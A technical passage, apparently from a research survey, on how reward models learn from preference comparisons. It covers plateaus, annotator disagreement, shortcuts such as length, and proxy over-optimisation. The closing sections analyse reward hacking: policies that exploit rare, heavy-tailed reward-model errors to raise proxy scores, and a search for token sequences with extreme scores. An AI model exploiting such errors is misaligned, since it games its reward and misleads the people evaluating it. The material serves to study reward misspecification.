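The simplest network of this kind is the committee machine. It has K hidden units, each a perceptron that outputs +1 or −1, and the network's output is their majority vote. The teacher and the student are both committee machines, usually of the same size.

Kinzel (2002), in *Theory of Interacting Neural Networks*, describes a similar network with two hidden units that sees each example only once, as a reward model usually does. The error falls quickly, then plateaus, and reaches zero only after a huge number of examples. On the plateau, each student unit overlaps equally with both teacher units, so the network behaves like a single perceptron. The error falls again when each student unit aligns with a different teacher unit, a change physicists call specialisation.

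The plateau comes from a symmetry. Swapping two hidden units doesn't change the output, so the data don't favour any particular matching of student units to teacher units. Early examples mostly reveal the average of the teacher's units, and a student whose units all follow that average already gets many labels right.

Aubin, Maillard and colleagues (2018), in *The committee machine*, calculated when the best possible student specialises, assuming noise-free labels and Gaussian inputs. With two hidden units, it takes 2.04 examples per input dimension, or about one per weight. With many hidden units, it takes about 7.65K examples per dimension, and the error then drops suddenly. For 4,096 inputs and 100 hidden units, that is 3.1 million examples. (A reward model scores two responses separately and subtracts, while a committee takes a single input, so this is only a rough guide for comparisons.)

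With many units, the error on the plateau is about 28%. Suppose a student has learned the average of the teacher's units perfectly but knows nothing about how they differ. Its total vote then has a correlation of 2/π ≈ 0.64 with the teacher's, and the arccosine formula gives an error of arccos(0.64)/π, or 28%. After specialisation, the error eventually falls as 1.25K/α, so reaching 5% takes about 25 × K examples per dimension.

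Even with enough data to learn the features, an efficient algorithm may fail to learn them. With many hidden units, approximate message passing stays on the plateau beyond 7.65K examples per dimension, and Aubin and colleagues concluded that it needs at least the order of K² to leave. Researchers widely believe that this algorithm is the best efficient one for such problems, so the team took its failure as strong evidence that no efficient method succeeds between those two amounts of data. They also proved the underlying replica formula, subject to one technical assumption.

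Not every network has such a plateau. *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine* (Afanah and Rosenow, 2025) studies networks that sum the outputs of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. When the teacher had far fewer hidden units than inputs, the student specialised at a definite point, and giving it more or fewer units than the teacher hardly moved that point. When the number of hidden units was a sizeable fraction of the number of inputs, the error fell smoothly. The calculation covers very noisy training and measures data on a scale that includes the noise level, so it doesn't give a number of examples.

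The type of label also matters. *Statistical physics and practical training of soft-committee machines* describes a network that jumps from poor to perfect generalisation at one example per weight when trained on the teacher's exact numerical outputs. A preference label supplies at most one bit, so we shouldn't expect a reward model to learn a rule perfectly from so few examples.

### Simple parts of a rule come first

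Plateaus can also occur with fixed features if a rule has a simple part and a complicated part. Dietrich, Opper and Sompolinsky showed this in *Statistical Mechanics of Support Vector Networks* for support vector machines, which are maximum-margin perceptrons with an expanded list of features. In their main example, the features are the d original inputs and the product of every pair of inputs, which gives about 8.4 million products for 4,096 inputs. The rule about brief or well-sourced responses needs one of these products, brevity times sourcing, with a negative weight.

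The student learns this kind of rule in two stages. With a number of examples proportional to d, it learns the linear part but nothing about the quadratic part, which acts like noise in the labels. The error approaches a plateau at

arccos(√L)/π,

where L is the linear part's share of the variance in the teacher's score. If the two parts contribute equally, the plateau is at 25%. Even if the quadratic part contributes only a tenth of the variance, the error stays at about 10%.

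The second stage needs a number of examples proportional to d². The error then falls as 0.25d²/n, so reaching 5% takes about 5d² examples, or 84 million for 4,096 inputs. This follows from the maximum-margin curve in the perceptron theory, where the error is 0.50 divided by the number of examples per feature. The features here are d²/2 products of inputs instead of the d inputs themselves. If only 100 input directions matter, 50,000 examples are enough to reach 5%. A cubic rule adds another plateau and needs a number of examples proportional to d³.

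A student that can learn complicated rules needs more data to learn a simple one. For a linear teacher, the quadratic student's error falls as α^(−2/3), compared with 1/α for a linear student. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes about 32 times as much data for the quadratic student, but only ten times as much for the linear one. Dietrich and colleagues still found no strong overfitting when the quadratic student had far more weights than examples.

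When the teacher was quadratic, the quadratic student did better than the linear one even during the first stage, when its quadratic weights were uncorrelated with the teacher's. Those weights let the student fit every training label, which the linear student can't do once there are too many examples.

### Networks as wide as their inputs

The committee results assume far fewer hidden units than inputs, but hidden layers in language models are usually at least as wide as their inputs. If the width grows in proportion to d, the number of weights grows as d², and theory suggests that the number of examples needed to learn the features does too.

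*Bayes-optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width (2023)* compares networks that learn their features with kernel methods, which use fixed features. Its formulas show that kernel methods are already optimal when the number of examples is proportional to d. When the number is proportional to d², the paper gives evidence that networks can learn features and reduce the error towards zero, while kernel methods learn only a quadratic approximation of the rule.

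*Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples (2024)* derives an exact formula for the optimal error when each hidden unit squares its input, and *Fundamental Limits of Matrix Sensing (2025)* proves it. Because many different sets of hidden units produce identical outputs in this case, a student can learn the teacher's outputs without identifying its individual units, so the proof covers a network that never specialises.

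*Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to other hidden units. With little data, the student learns only combinations of the teacher's units. With more data, it aligns with individual units, starting with those that affect the output most. If the units are S-shaped and symmetric around zero, like tanh, the teacher's rule has no quadratic part for the student to learn first, so the error stays constant until the student aligns with individual units, and then drops suddenly.

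The researchers don't expect their formulas to be exact, but the predictions closely matched simulations with 150 inputs and 75 hidden units. Those simulations started near the teacher, so they show what can be learned from the data, not whether training would find it. When training started from random weights, with ReLU units that all had the same output weight, the student never specialised. In other cases, ordinary training found the specialised solution, but the time needed grew exponentially with d.

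Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) found in *Statistical physics of deep learning* that specialisation spreads from the early layers to the later ones. Deeper layers need more data, so rules produced by deeper teachers are harder to learn.

One large plateau can also break up into many small ones. Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, studied teachers whose hidden units differ in strength. A student can learn unit i only if

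(n/d) · vᵢ²/(Δ + ε) > τ,

where vᵢ is the unit's output weight, Δ is the variance of the label noise, ε is the student's squared error, and τ depends on the type of hidden unit. Units that the student hasn't learned add to ε, so they make the others harder to learn.

Suppose the i-th strongest unit has an output weight proportional to 1/i. Four times as much data then lets the student learn twice as many units and halves its squared error. Once it has learned all the units, its squared error falls as 1/n. The boundary error is roughly proportional to the square root of the squared error, so halving the boundary error takes 16 times as much data while the student is still learning units and four times as much afterwards.

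Each new unit causes a small drop in the learning curve, and many such drops together look like a smooth power law. Fixed features with a power-law spectrum can produce the same shape, so a shallow, straight learning curve doesn't show whether a network is learning new features.

Nguyen and Barbier also trained students with Adam, a standard optimisation method, using 200 inputs and a teacher with 100 hidden units. With 40,000 examples, students with fewer than 100 hidden units did better than those with the full 100, which overfitted directions that the data couldn't determine. Even with much more data, the weakest 5% or so of the units remained unlearned.

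The derivation is heuristic. Simulations match the predicted errors, but they started with the learnable units equal to the teacher's, so they don't test how many units are learnable. The sudden drops also require hidden units without a quadratic component. A single ReLU unit has no threshold, and language models mostly use units closer to ReLU than to tanh, so their learning curves may be smoother.

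| Network and what it learns | Examples needed | For d = 4,096 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-unit committee, specialisation | 2.04d | 8,400 | Replica formula proved under one assumption |
| 100-unit committee, specialisation | 7.65Kd | 3.1 million | Large-K limit of the same formula |
| Quadratic support vector machine, 5% error | 5d² | 84 million | Replica calculation |
| Wide network, specialisation | proportional to d² | tens of millions, if the constant is near 1 | Approximate formula, checked in simulations |
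| Wide network with squaring units, optimal error | proportional to d² | tens of millions, if the constant is near 1 | Proved |

### A flat curve may not be the end

A developer who sees accuracy level off can't conclude that the boundary has settled, because the network may be on a plateau before its error drops again. The developer also can't tell a plateau from label noise by accuracy alone. A support vector machine that has learned only the linear half of a noise-free rule is right 75% of the time. A perceptron that has learned its rule perfectly would have about the same accuracy if the labels were noisy, with β between 1 and 2.

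The flip-rate check can fail here as well. Suppose one student trains on half of a dataset and another on all of it, and both have learned only the linear part of the rule. They will rank almost every pair the same way, even though a quarter of their rankings are wrong. The earlier rule that the flip rate equals the remaining boundary error assumes the error keeps falling as 1/√α, which isn't true on a plateau.

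Random draws from the posterior would still disagree, because each would contain a different version of the unlearned part of the rule. But this approach requires sampling the weights of the whole network, which is much harder than sampling a head. It also works only if the network can represent the unlearned part.

A simpler check is to compare the model's accuracy with how often two human annotators agree. If annotators prefer the first response with probability p, two of them agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². A perfect model matches one annotator with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger, and this is never less than the chance that two annotators agree. So if two annotators agree on 80% of pairs but the model's accuracy on the same kind of pairs has levelled off at 75%, the model can still improve. A model whose accuracy is above the agreement rate may also have room to improve,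 because the highest possible accuracy can be well above that rate.

Collecting enough data to reach the next drop in error may be impractical. With 4,096 inputs, tens of thousands of noise-free examples determine the linear part of a rule fairly well, but the quadratic part takes tens of millions. Between those sizes, doubling the dataset would change very little. A developer in that range would probably gain more from a network that already has the right features than from another 100,000 comparisons.

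Two results from reward models may be examples of plateaus: the threshold at about 2,000 comparisons in the experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, and the sudden drop in training loss of the largest model trained on forum votes. Neither shows that hidden units specialised.

### Does fine-tuning change the features much?

The plateau theory mostly describes networks trained from scratch. A reward model starts from a pretrained language model, which may already have the features it needs. If so, fine-tuning could be close to perceptron learning even when developers train every layer.

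To see why, suppose that training changes the weights only slightly, from w₀ to w₀ + δ. The new score of a response is then approximately

r(w₀ + δ) ≈ r(w₀) + δ · ∇r(w₀),

where ∇r(w₀) lists how sensitive the score is to each weight. This list depends on the response but stays fixed during training, so it acts as a feature vector with one entry for every weight in the network. The student is again a perceptron, with δ as its weight vector. Physicists call this the lazy regime. The perceptron curves would then apply, using the effective dimension of these longer feature vectors.

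Training for a single pass limits how far the weights can move, which supports this picture. The experiments with principal components also support it, since they suggest that labels had little left to add, although developers had already trained those models on preferences.

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, point out that other researchers have easily undone safety fine-tuning, and suggest that it makes only shallow changes to a network. This evidence comes from language models used as policies, so it doesn't guarantee that training a reward model also makes only small changes. Ariosto derived a bound on the generalisation error of deep networks that depends on the size of the last layer, not the total number of weights. This gives some reason to use 4,096 instead of 8 billion as the dimension, even when all layers train.

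The strongest evidence that feature learning matters comes from small networks. In *Statistical physics of deep learning*, Barbier and colleagues compared last-layer training with full training at several data sizes. The teacher had 150 inputs and 75 hidden units. One student had about 34,000 random features, and they trained only its output weights, with a penalty tuned for the task. The other had the teacher's architecture, and they trained all of its roughly 11,000 weights. The fully trained network had lower errors with a third as many trained weights.

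But the comparison favours full training in two ways. The fully trained network started near the teacher, which a developer can't arrange, and it was compared with random features, which should be far worse than pretrained ones. The clothing classifier described earlier also shows that training can change features substantially, but it too learned from scratch.

For reward models, one could answer the question with three students that start from the same language model and learn from the same gold-model labels. One trains only the head, another trains every layer, and a third uses the linear approximation above, with its features fixed at their starting values. Training each on, say, 5,000, 20,000, 80,000 and 320,000 comparisons should give one of these patterns:

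| Student | Last layer has the right features | Other layers have them | Features must change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | Error keeps falling | Error levels off | Error levels off |
| Linear approximation | Error keeps falling | Error keeps falling | Error levels off |
| Every layer | Error keeps falling | Error keeps falling | Error may level off, then drops |

Testing on only the smallest datasets could be misleading. A student that trains only the head has fewer directions to learn, so with 5,000 comparisons it may do better than a student that also learns its features, but with 320,000 it may do worse.

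Whether a reward model must learn new features may well depend on the preference, so a single answer for all preferences would be unjustified. Pretraining probably supplies features for politeness or length, while an unusual rule that combines several qualities may require new ones.

### When a simpler, less accurate solution wins

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes a related way that more data can change what a network learns. It applies to networks in which many weight settings produce the same outputs. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the theory to argue that training may favour a simple solution over the intended one, even if the intended one fits the data better.

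Consider two regions of weights, one around each solution. With n examples, the posterior probability of a region is approximately proportional to

exp(−nℓ − λ log n),

where ℓ is the average loss there and λ, the local learning coefficient, measures complexity. For an ordinary statistical model, λ is half the number of weights. In a neural network it can be much smaller, because many changes to the weights hardly affect the output.

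Suppose that the complex solution has a lower loss by Δℓ and a higher learning coefficient by Δλ. The posterior favours the simple solution as long as

n/log n < Δλ/Δℓ.

The advantage of a better fit grows in proportion to n, while the penalty for complexity grows only as log n, so the more accurate solution is favored once n is large enough. A similar trade-off between energy and entropy keeps a committee machine on its plateau.

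| Difference in loss per comparison | Difference in λ | Comparisons before the accurate solution wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 9,100 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 117,000 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 1.4 million |

Label noise delays the switch because it shrinks the differences in loss. At β = 1, learning the entire rule lowers the Bradley-Terry loss by less than 0.1. If a quality of responses decides only one comparison in 500, learning it might lower the average loss by about 0.0002. Even if learning it takes just one extra weight (Δλ = 0.5), the solution that ignores the quality would have higher posterior probability until there are roughly 25,000 comparisons. This estimate uses a large-n approximation that omits smaller terms, including any initial preference for one solution.

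The theory describes Bayesian posteriors, but developers train networks by gradient descent. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment by Carroll and colleagues as evidence that the theory still applies. In the experiment, transformers, the type of network behind language models, learned to solve regression problems from examples in their input. During training, they first approached a general solution with a lower estimated λ, then moved to one that relied on memorisation and had a higher estimated λ.

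The theory predicts this order if more training steps have the same effect as more examples. But the experiment didn't test whether the switch happens at the predicted number of examples, and it didn't involve human preferences. Here the simpler solution was the one that generalised, so a preference for simplicity can help as well as harm.

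## Can the boundary settle on the wrong rule?

The rankings can be wrong even when further comparisons no longer change them. If no weight vector reproduces the teacher's labels, the student still converges, but its boundary error levels off above zero. Flip rates can't detect this error because all the students share it.

### A rule that no student can learn

Inoue, Nishimori and Kabashima, in *A Simple Perceptron that Learns Non-Monotonic Rules*, trained a perceptron student on labels from a teacher that reverses its rule when two inputs differ a lot. Let x = t·z be the difference between two responses in some quality, such as detail, scaled to be standard normal. The teacher labels the more detailed response as better if |x| is below a threshold a, and the less detailed one as better if |x| is above it.

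When a = 1.3 and three responses have 0, 1 and 2 units of detail, the teacher prefers 1 unit to 0 and 2 to 1, but also 0 to 2. These preferences form a cycle, so a larger reward model couldn't reproduce them either.

A student that points exactly along t misranks every pair with |x| > a. When a is above 0.80, no perceptron can do better, so the lowest possible error rate is 2H(a), where H(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds a. When a is smaller, the best student points partly away from the teacher.

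The annealed approximation is unreliable for such rules. Seung and colleagues also found that noisier training can lower the error on new examples, and that there can be many separate near-best solutions with high barriers between them.

Inoue and colleagues used the replica method to calculate the learning curve for a student that makes as few training errors as possible. For a > 0.80, the gap between its error and the floor shrinks as 1/α, sometimes after a sudden drop in error. The drop comes at about 15 examples per dimension for a = 1.3 and 47 for a = 1.0. With 4,096 features, 47 examples per dimension is about 193,000 comparisons. For a = 1.0, the poor solution remains locally stable however much data there is, so a student that improves in small steps could get stuck there.

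Developers minimise the Bradley-Terry loss, not the number of errors, and this can lead to a worse boundary. For Gaussian feature differences with equal spread, setting the average gradient of the loss to zero gives

E[y z] = E[tanh(w·z/2) z],

where y = ±1 is the label and E is an average over all pairs. The right-hand side points along w, because the parts of z at right angles to w average out. With unlimited data, the student therefore points along E[y z], which is the average of the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's. This holds whatever process produced the labels.

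| Threshold a | Pairs that the teacher reverses | Lowest possible error | Error after unlimited Bradley-Terry training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1.3 | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| 1.0 | 32% | 32% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 29% | 38% |

At a = 1.0, the student ends up worse than random guessing. The teacher reverses only 32% of pairs, but these have the largest differences and make up 61% of the sum of |x|, so they outweigh the rest in the average.

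*On-line learning of non-monotonic rules by simple perceptron*, a longer paper by Inoue, Nishimori and Kabashima, reports the same reversal for a rule that adds up the chosen-minus-rejected differences. The reversal occurs whenever a is below 1.18. For a = 1.0, the student's error rises steadily from 50% towards 68% as examples are added.

They also found that the reversed region slows this student's convergence in the same way as random label flips. A threshold of a = 2 has the same effect as flipping about 14% of labels, so a developer can't tell an unlearnable rule from noise by the rate of learning alone.

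### Annotators who want different things

Suppose a share p of the labels comes from annotators who follow teacher t₁, and the rest from annotators who follow t₂. Both vectors have length 1, and both groups are equally noisy. The average chosen-minus-rejected difference then points along

p t₁ + (1 − p) t₂,

so the student settles in this direction. The table shows the student's boundary error for each group when 70% of the labels come from the first.

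| Angle between teachers | Pairs on which they disagree | Error for the majority | Error for the minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 9% | 24% |
| 90° | 50% | 13% | 37% |
| 120° | 67% | 14% | 53% |

More comparisons from the same mixture don't change these numbers. At 120°, the reward model disagrees with the minority more than half the time. The compromise also predicts the labels less accurately than the majority's teacher would. At 60°, it contradicts 14% of noise-free labels, compared with 10% for that teacher.

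Sarao Mannelli, Gerace and colleagues (2022) solved a more general version with the replica method in *Bias-inducing geometries*. Their two groups have different input distributions as well as different teachers. A single student favours the larger group. Even if both groups follow the same rule, the student can be less accurate for the smaller one when labels correlate with group membership, especially if data are scarce. Equal numbers of examples don't guarantee equal accuracy, because a group with more varied inputs needs more of them.

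Training a separate student for each group usually hurts the smaller group if the two rules are similar, because its student can't learn from the larger group's data. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues got better results by training two students with a penalty that keeps their weights close together. A developer could do the same with reward models, but would need to know or infer which group labelled each comparison.

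Real disagreement often looks like a mixture of groups. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) examined two datasets of human judgments and often found clusters or opposite camps instead of small variations around an average. A single reward hides these groups. If two equal groups have exactly opposite preferences about a feature, their labels cancel and the feature's weight goes to zero, as it would if nobody cared about the feature. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) similarly notes that disagreement shrinks the difference in reward under standard training.

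*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's identity or the labelling instructions. In part of Anthropic's dataset, annotators chose the more helpful response, and in the rest they chose the less harmful one. The input to a reward model trained on the combined data doesn't include which instruction applied.

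Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that predict a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single number. The distributions showed where helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. When the researchers penalised responses with uncertain scores, the models much less often favoured responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards.

With more data, a model can learn diverse values if they apply to different prompts, but not if they require opposite answers to the same prompt. Im and Li (2024), in *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, analysed a case in which each of K values governs its own kind of prompt. With Q examples per value, their bound on the error is 2KQ²e^(−Q/45), which falls towards zero as Q grows. The bound drops below 5% at about 880 examples per value for ten values and 1,110 for a thousand.

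### When preferences break the Bradley-Terry formula

If preferences don't follow the formula, maximum likelihood still returns a reward function. Pukdee and colleagues prove that it returns the one whose predicted probabilities are closest to the true ones, measured by KL divergence averaged over the pairs in the dataset. This average weights each pair by how often people compare it, so pairs that nobody compares don't count.

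They tested this on two synthetic sets of preferences, one that follows the formula and one that doesn't. Both sets had the same closest Bradley-Terry model. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, both students approached the same rewards. The average error in predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the first set, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points for the second.

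The choice of pairs can even decide which response gets the highest reward. Suppose 60% of judges rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If judges compare only A with B, A gets the higher reward because 60% prefer it. Including C, which nobody ranks first, makes B the winner if judges compare all three pairs equally often. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with equal numbers of comparisons and no restriction on the rewards, the Bradley-Terry loss ranks responses by their average win rate, a voting rule called the Borda count. Here A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 70%, because everyone prefers B to C.

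*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that linear rewards can reverse a preference that every judge shares. Its example has two features, say length and accuracy. Most judges want long, accurate responses, with weights (1, 1), while the others only want short ones, with weights (−1, 0). The judges compare responses at (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), which the two groups rank in opposite orders.

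The loss is lowest when the rewards of these three responses are equally spaced. A reward based on length alone achieves this, so accuracy gets no weight. Both groups prefer a response at (−0.1, 0.2), which is slightly shorter and more accurate, to the one at (0, 0), but the student ranks it lower. Ge and colleagues showed that such a reversal can persist even when the training data include the reversed pair.

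Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute this to a limit on the size of the student's weights. When judges disagree, large weights increase the loss. Comparisons that are common or involve large differences then have the most influence on how the student distributes its limited weight. More flexible reward models don't solve the problem, since the researchers constructed similar failures for polynomials of any fixed degree and for networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded weights.

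At least for linear rewards, the student never reverses a unanimous preference if the data are balanced, meaning that the feature differences point equally often in every direction and all have the same length. In the two-teacher formula, the student is a sum of t₁ and t₂ with positive weights, so it favours any response that both teachers favour. Uniform directions alone are not enough, because longer differences can still dominate.

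Another option is to constrain the reward using preferences that the judges share. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, penalise a linear reward for each unanimous or majority preference it reverses. On a real dataset with labels from individual annotators, the penalised reward reversed 16% fewer of these preferences than a reward trained with ordinary Bradley-Terry. The method needs several people's judgments of the same responses, which many preference datasets lack.

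### Shortcuts

A reward model can also learn to rely on a feature that merely accompanies quality. A label doesn't include the reason for a preference, a limit that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also stresses. If better responses are usually longer, the model may therefore base part of its score on length.

This may not disappear with more data. Suppose judges care only about quality, and that differences in quality and length have a correlation of 0.5. Suppose also that the network's quality feature has an independent error that varies as much as quality does. For Gaussian features, the Bradley-Terry loss then gives length two-thirds as much weight as the quality feature, even with unlimited data. The table shows how often the student misranks pairs by quality.

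| Correlation of length and quality in new pairs | Error using length | Error ignoring length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, as in training | 23% | 25% |
| 0 | 28% | 25% |
| −0.5 | 33% | 25% |

Length is useful evidence of quality on pairs like the training pairs, so the student that uses it would score higher on held-out pairs of the same kind. Using length does harm only when its correlation with quality changes. Collecting training pairs in which length and quality are uncorrelated brings the weight on length to zero.

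If the network could measure quality exactly, length would eventually lose its weight anyway, but this could take a lot of data. With a correlation of 0.99, separating length from quality takes roughly 50 times as much data as with no correlation. If 10% of the pairs break the correlation, that falls to about five times.

Pukdee and colleagues describe the same problem in terms of "connectivity", which measures how well the comparisons cover the differences that matter on new pairs. For a linear reward, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, and it falls towards zero as two features become inseparable.

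They trained linear reward heads on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions.

| Training data | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dataset | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Accuracy varied by eight points with the amount of data held constant. Connectivity may explain why SHP did better than the two safety-focused datasets, but not why UltraFeedback did best. UltraFeedback's comparisons had larger reward differences and came from the same source as the test.

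Evidence from larger reward models is mixed. Skywork's unfiltered pairs didn't improve its reward model, which is consistent with a systematic error that more data can't remove. But the models trained on forum votes became more neutral about style, so some shortcuts do fade. Neither experiment isolated a single shortcut, so they don't show whether shortcuts more often persist or fade.

### Biased labels in rare situations

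Errors are harder to find if they affect only a few prompts, such as medical questions on which annotators trust a confident tone. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) derives a lower bound on the number of queries needed in such cases. The derivation uses two possible worlds that differ only in which response is better on a share s of prompts. On those prompts, a label favours a given response with probability ½ + ε in one world and ½ − ε in the other. On all other prompts, a label is equally likely to favour either response.

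Let γ be the average reward lost by acting as if in the wrong world. After n queries, any learner's expected loss in the worse of the two worlds is at least

(γ/4) exp(−n s κ), where κ = 4ε artanh(2ε).

For s = 1% and ε = 0.1, reducing the loss to γ/100 takes at least 4,000 queries. If only one prompt in 1,000 is affected, it takes at least 40,000.

Knowing which prompts are affected saves most of the labelling. The learner can then draw prompts until it finds an affected one, ask for a label only there, and follow the majority of the labels. Gaikwad shows that a loss of η requires at most

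ln(γ/η)/(2sε²)

prompts on average. For η = γ/100 and s = 1%, this is about 23,000 prompts, but only 230 of them need labels. The number of labels stays at 230 however rare the affected prompts are. A learner without this knowledge would have to label all 23,000 to get the same 230 useful labels.

The paper's description of the bias has a problem, though. In one of its worlds, labels on the affected prompts lean towards the better response, and in the other they lean towards the worse one. But the better response also differs between the worlds, so with two responses the labels come out the same in both. The learner then couldn't tell the worlds apart with any number of labels, even if it knew which prompts were affected. The formulas work if the labels lean at least slightly towards the better response in both worlds. If annotators are wrong more often than right, a developer also needs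 a more reliable source of labels for those prompts, such as experts.

### Is a compromise good enough?

One could reply that a reward model for many people should settle on a compromise. Hollender and Kraiczy make a similar point about majority rule. If two groups want different things, following the majority on every pair makes the boundary jump from one group's rule to the other's when the second group's share passes 50%. In many applications, a rule between the two may be preferable.

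A compromise can also be more accurate than any of the people whose preferences it combines. In *Statistical Mechanics of Online Learning for Ensemble Teachers*, Miyoshi and Okada studied a student that learns from several imperfect teachers scattered around a true one. The student learns from numerical outputs, but the formula for mixed teachers gives the same result for comparisons. Teachers that each have an overlap of 0.7 with the true teacher misrank 25% of pairs. If their mistakes are independent, a student of three such teachers eventually misranks 17%, and a student of twenty 7%.

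This works only for mistakes that the teachers don't share. If the overlap between any two teachers is 0.6 instead of the 0.49 that independent mistakes would give, the error can't fall below 14%, even with unlimited teachers and labels.

If people disagree because their values differ, not because some make mistakes, there may be no true teacher for the reward model to approach, and the boundary it learns depends on how much weight each group gets. In Bradley-Terry training, that weight depends mostly on how many labels the group supplies. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The majority gains a little, while some students miss information they need to afford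 college.

Stronger preferences count for more because they make labels more consistent, but only up to a limit. By the formula for E[y z], a label from someone with perfectly consistent preferences has at most 1.9 times the influence of a label from someone with β = 1. Low-income students therefore can't outweigh a majority four times as large, no matter how much the grant matters to them.

Taking a majority vote before training can make this worse. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites evidence that majority voting under-represents some social groups. Annotators may also have an incentive to misreport their preferences, since exaggerating a disagreement can move the reward model towards their own views.

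*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators sometimes answer without having a preference, and that researchers can't yet identify those answers. If annotators without a preference tend to pick the longer response, they shift the boundary just as annotators who prefer longer responses would.

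## Does a settled boundary hold once a policy is trained against it?

Boundary error measures mistakes on pairs that resemble the training pairs. A policy trained against a reward model moves towards whatever scores highest, so it soon produces responses unlike those the annotators compared. A boundary that has settled on familiar pairs can be badly wrong on these new ones. The idealised theory does not predict this, because in the Gaussian case optimising harder never makes the policy worse.

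### Why the Gaussian case never gets worse

Let p be a response's proxy score and g its gold reward, both scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. If the two are jointly Gaussian with correlation R, then

g = R p + √(1 − R²) e,

where e is a standard normal number independent of p. Best-of-N keeps the response with the largest p, which has no effect on e, so e averages to zero. The gold gain is therefore

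R · m_N,

where m_N is the expected maximum of N standard normal numbers. It is 1.54 for N = 10, 2.51 for N = 100 and 3.24 for N = 1,000, and it keeps growing. The proxy score overstates the gain by (1 − R) m_N, but the gold reward never falls as long as R is positive.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty behaves the same way. When the policy has moved a KL divergence of K, the average proxy score has risen by √(2K) and the gold reward by R√(2K).

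Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall, so their experiment was no longer in the Gaussian case. Such a fall is evidence that the perceptron curves no longer apply, and adding more comparisons of the same kind as before may not reverse it.

### What can make the gold score fall

One possible cause is a small number of very large errors. Suppose a proxy matches the gold reward exactly, except that it overrates one response in 1,000 by 10 standard deviations, regardless of the response's quality. Its correlation with the gold reward is still 0.95. The table compares this proxy with a Gaussian proxy that has the same correlation.

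| N | Gold gain, Gaussian errors | Gold gain, rare large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.47 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.39 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.09 | 1.37 |

With 1,000 responses, at least one is overrated 63% of the time, and it wins. (If all the errors have the same size, the gain eventually recovers, because best-of-N starts choosing the best of several overrated responses. It doesn't recover if a larger N keeps turning up larger errors.)

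A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if proxy scores are heavy-tailed, some policies get an arbitrarily high average proxy score while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy. Such a policy behaves normally almost all the time but occasionally produces a response whose proxy score has an enormous error.

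Suppose a reward model's errors follow a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom. A policy that produces errors above 1,000 in 1% of its responses raises the average score by about 15, at a KL divergence of only 0.15. Producing errors above 100,000 in 0.01% of responses produces the same increase at a KL divergence of 0.002. If the errors were Gaussian with the same variance, that increase would need a KL divergence of 37.5. A KL penalty therefore offers little protection against heavy-tailed errors.

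Best-of-N is safer in this respect because it can make any response at most N times as likely as before. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that the score under best-of-N grows only as a power of log N for a broad family of heavy-tailed rewards.

Kwa and colleagues show that weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit if the proxy's errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. Light tails alone are not enough. In their example, the true reward is standard normal, and the proxy is exact for very good and very bad responses but has an error with standard deviation 2 for ordinary ones. The errors are light-tailed and average to zero, yet the highest scores go to ordinary responses with large positive errors, so selecting hard enough for a high score brings the true reward back to average.

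Independent errors can't push the gold reward below its starting level, because a better response is always more likely to get a high score. A fall below that level means the errors raise the scores of bad responses more than those of good ones.

To see which explanation fits real reward models, Kwa and colleagues measured the scores that two open ones gave. On 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, the scores from the 7-billion-parameter Starling model looked approximately normal. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Using the highest-scoring one in 1% of responses would have produced a KL divergence of 13 and raised the average score by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of all possible text, so it can't rule out heavy tails. Still, Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that Gao and colleagues saw errors that depend on quality.

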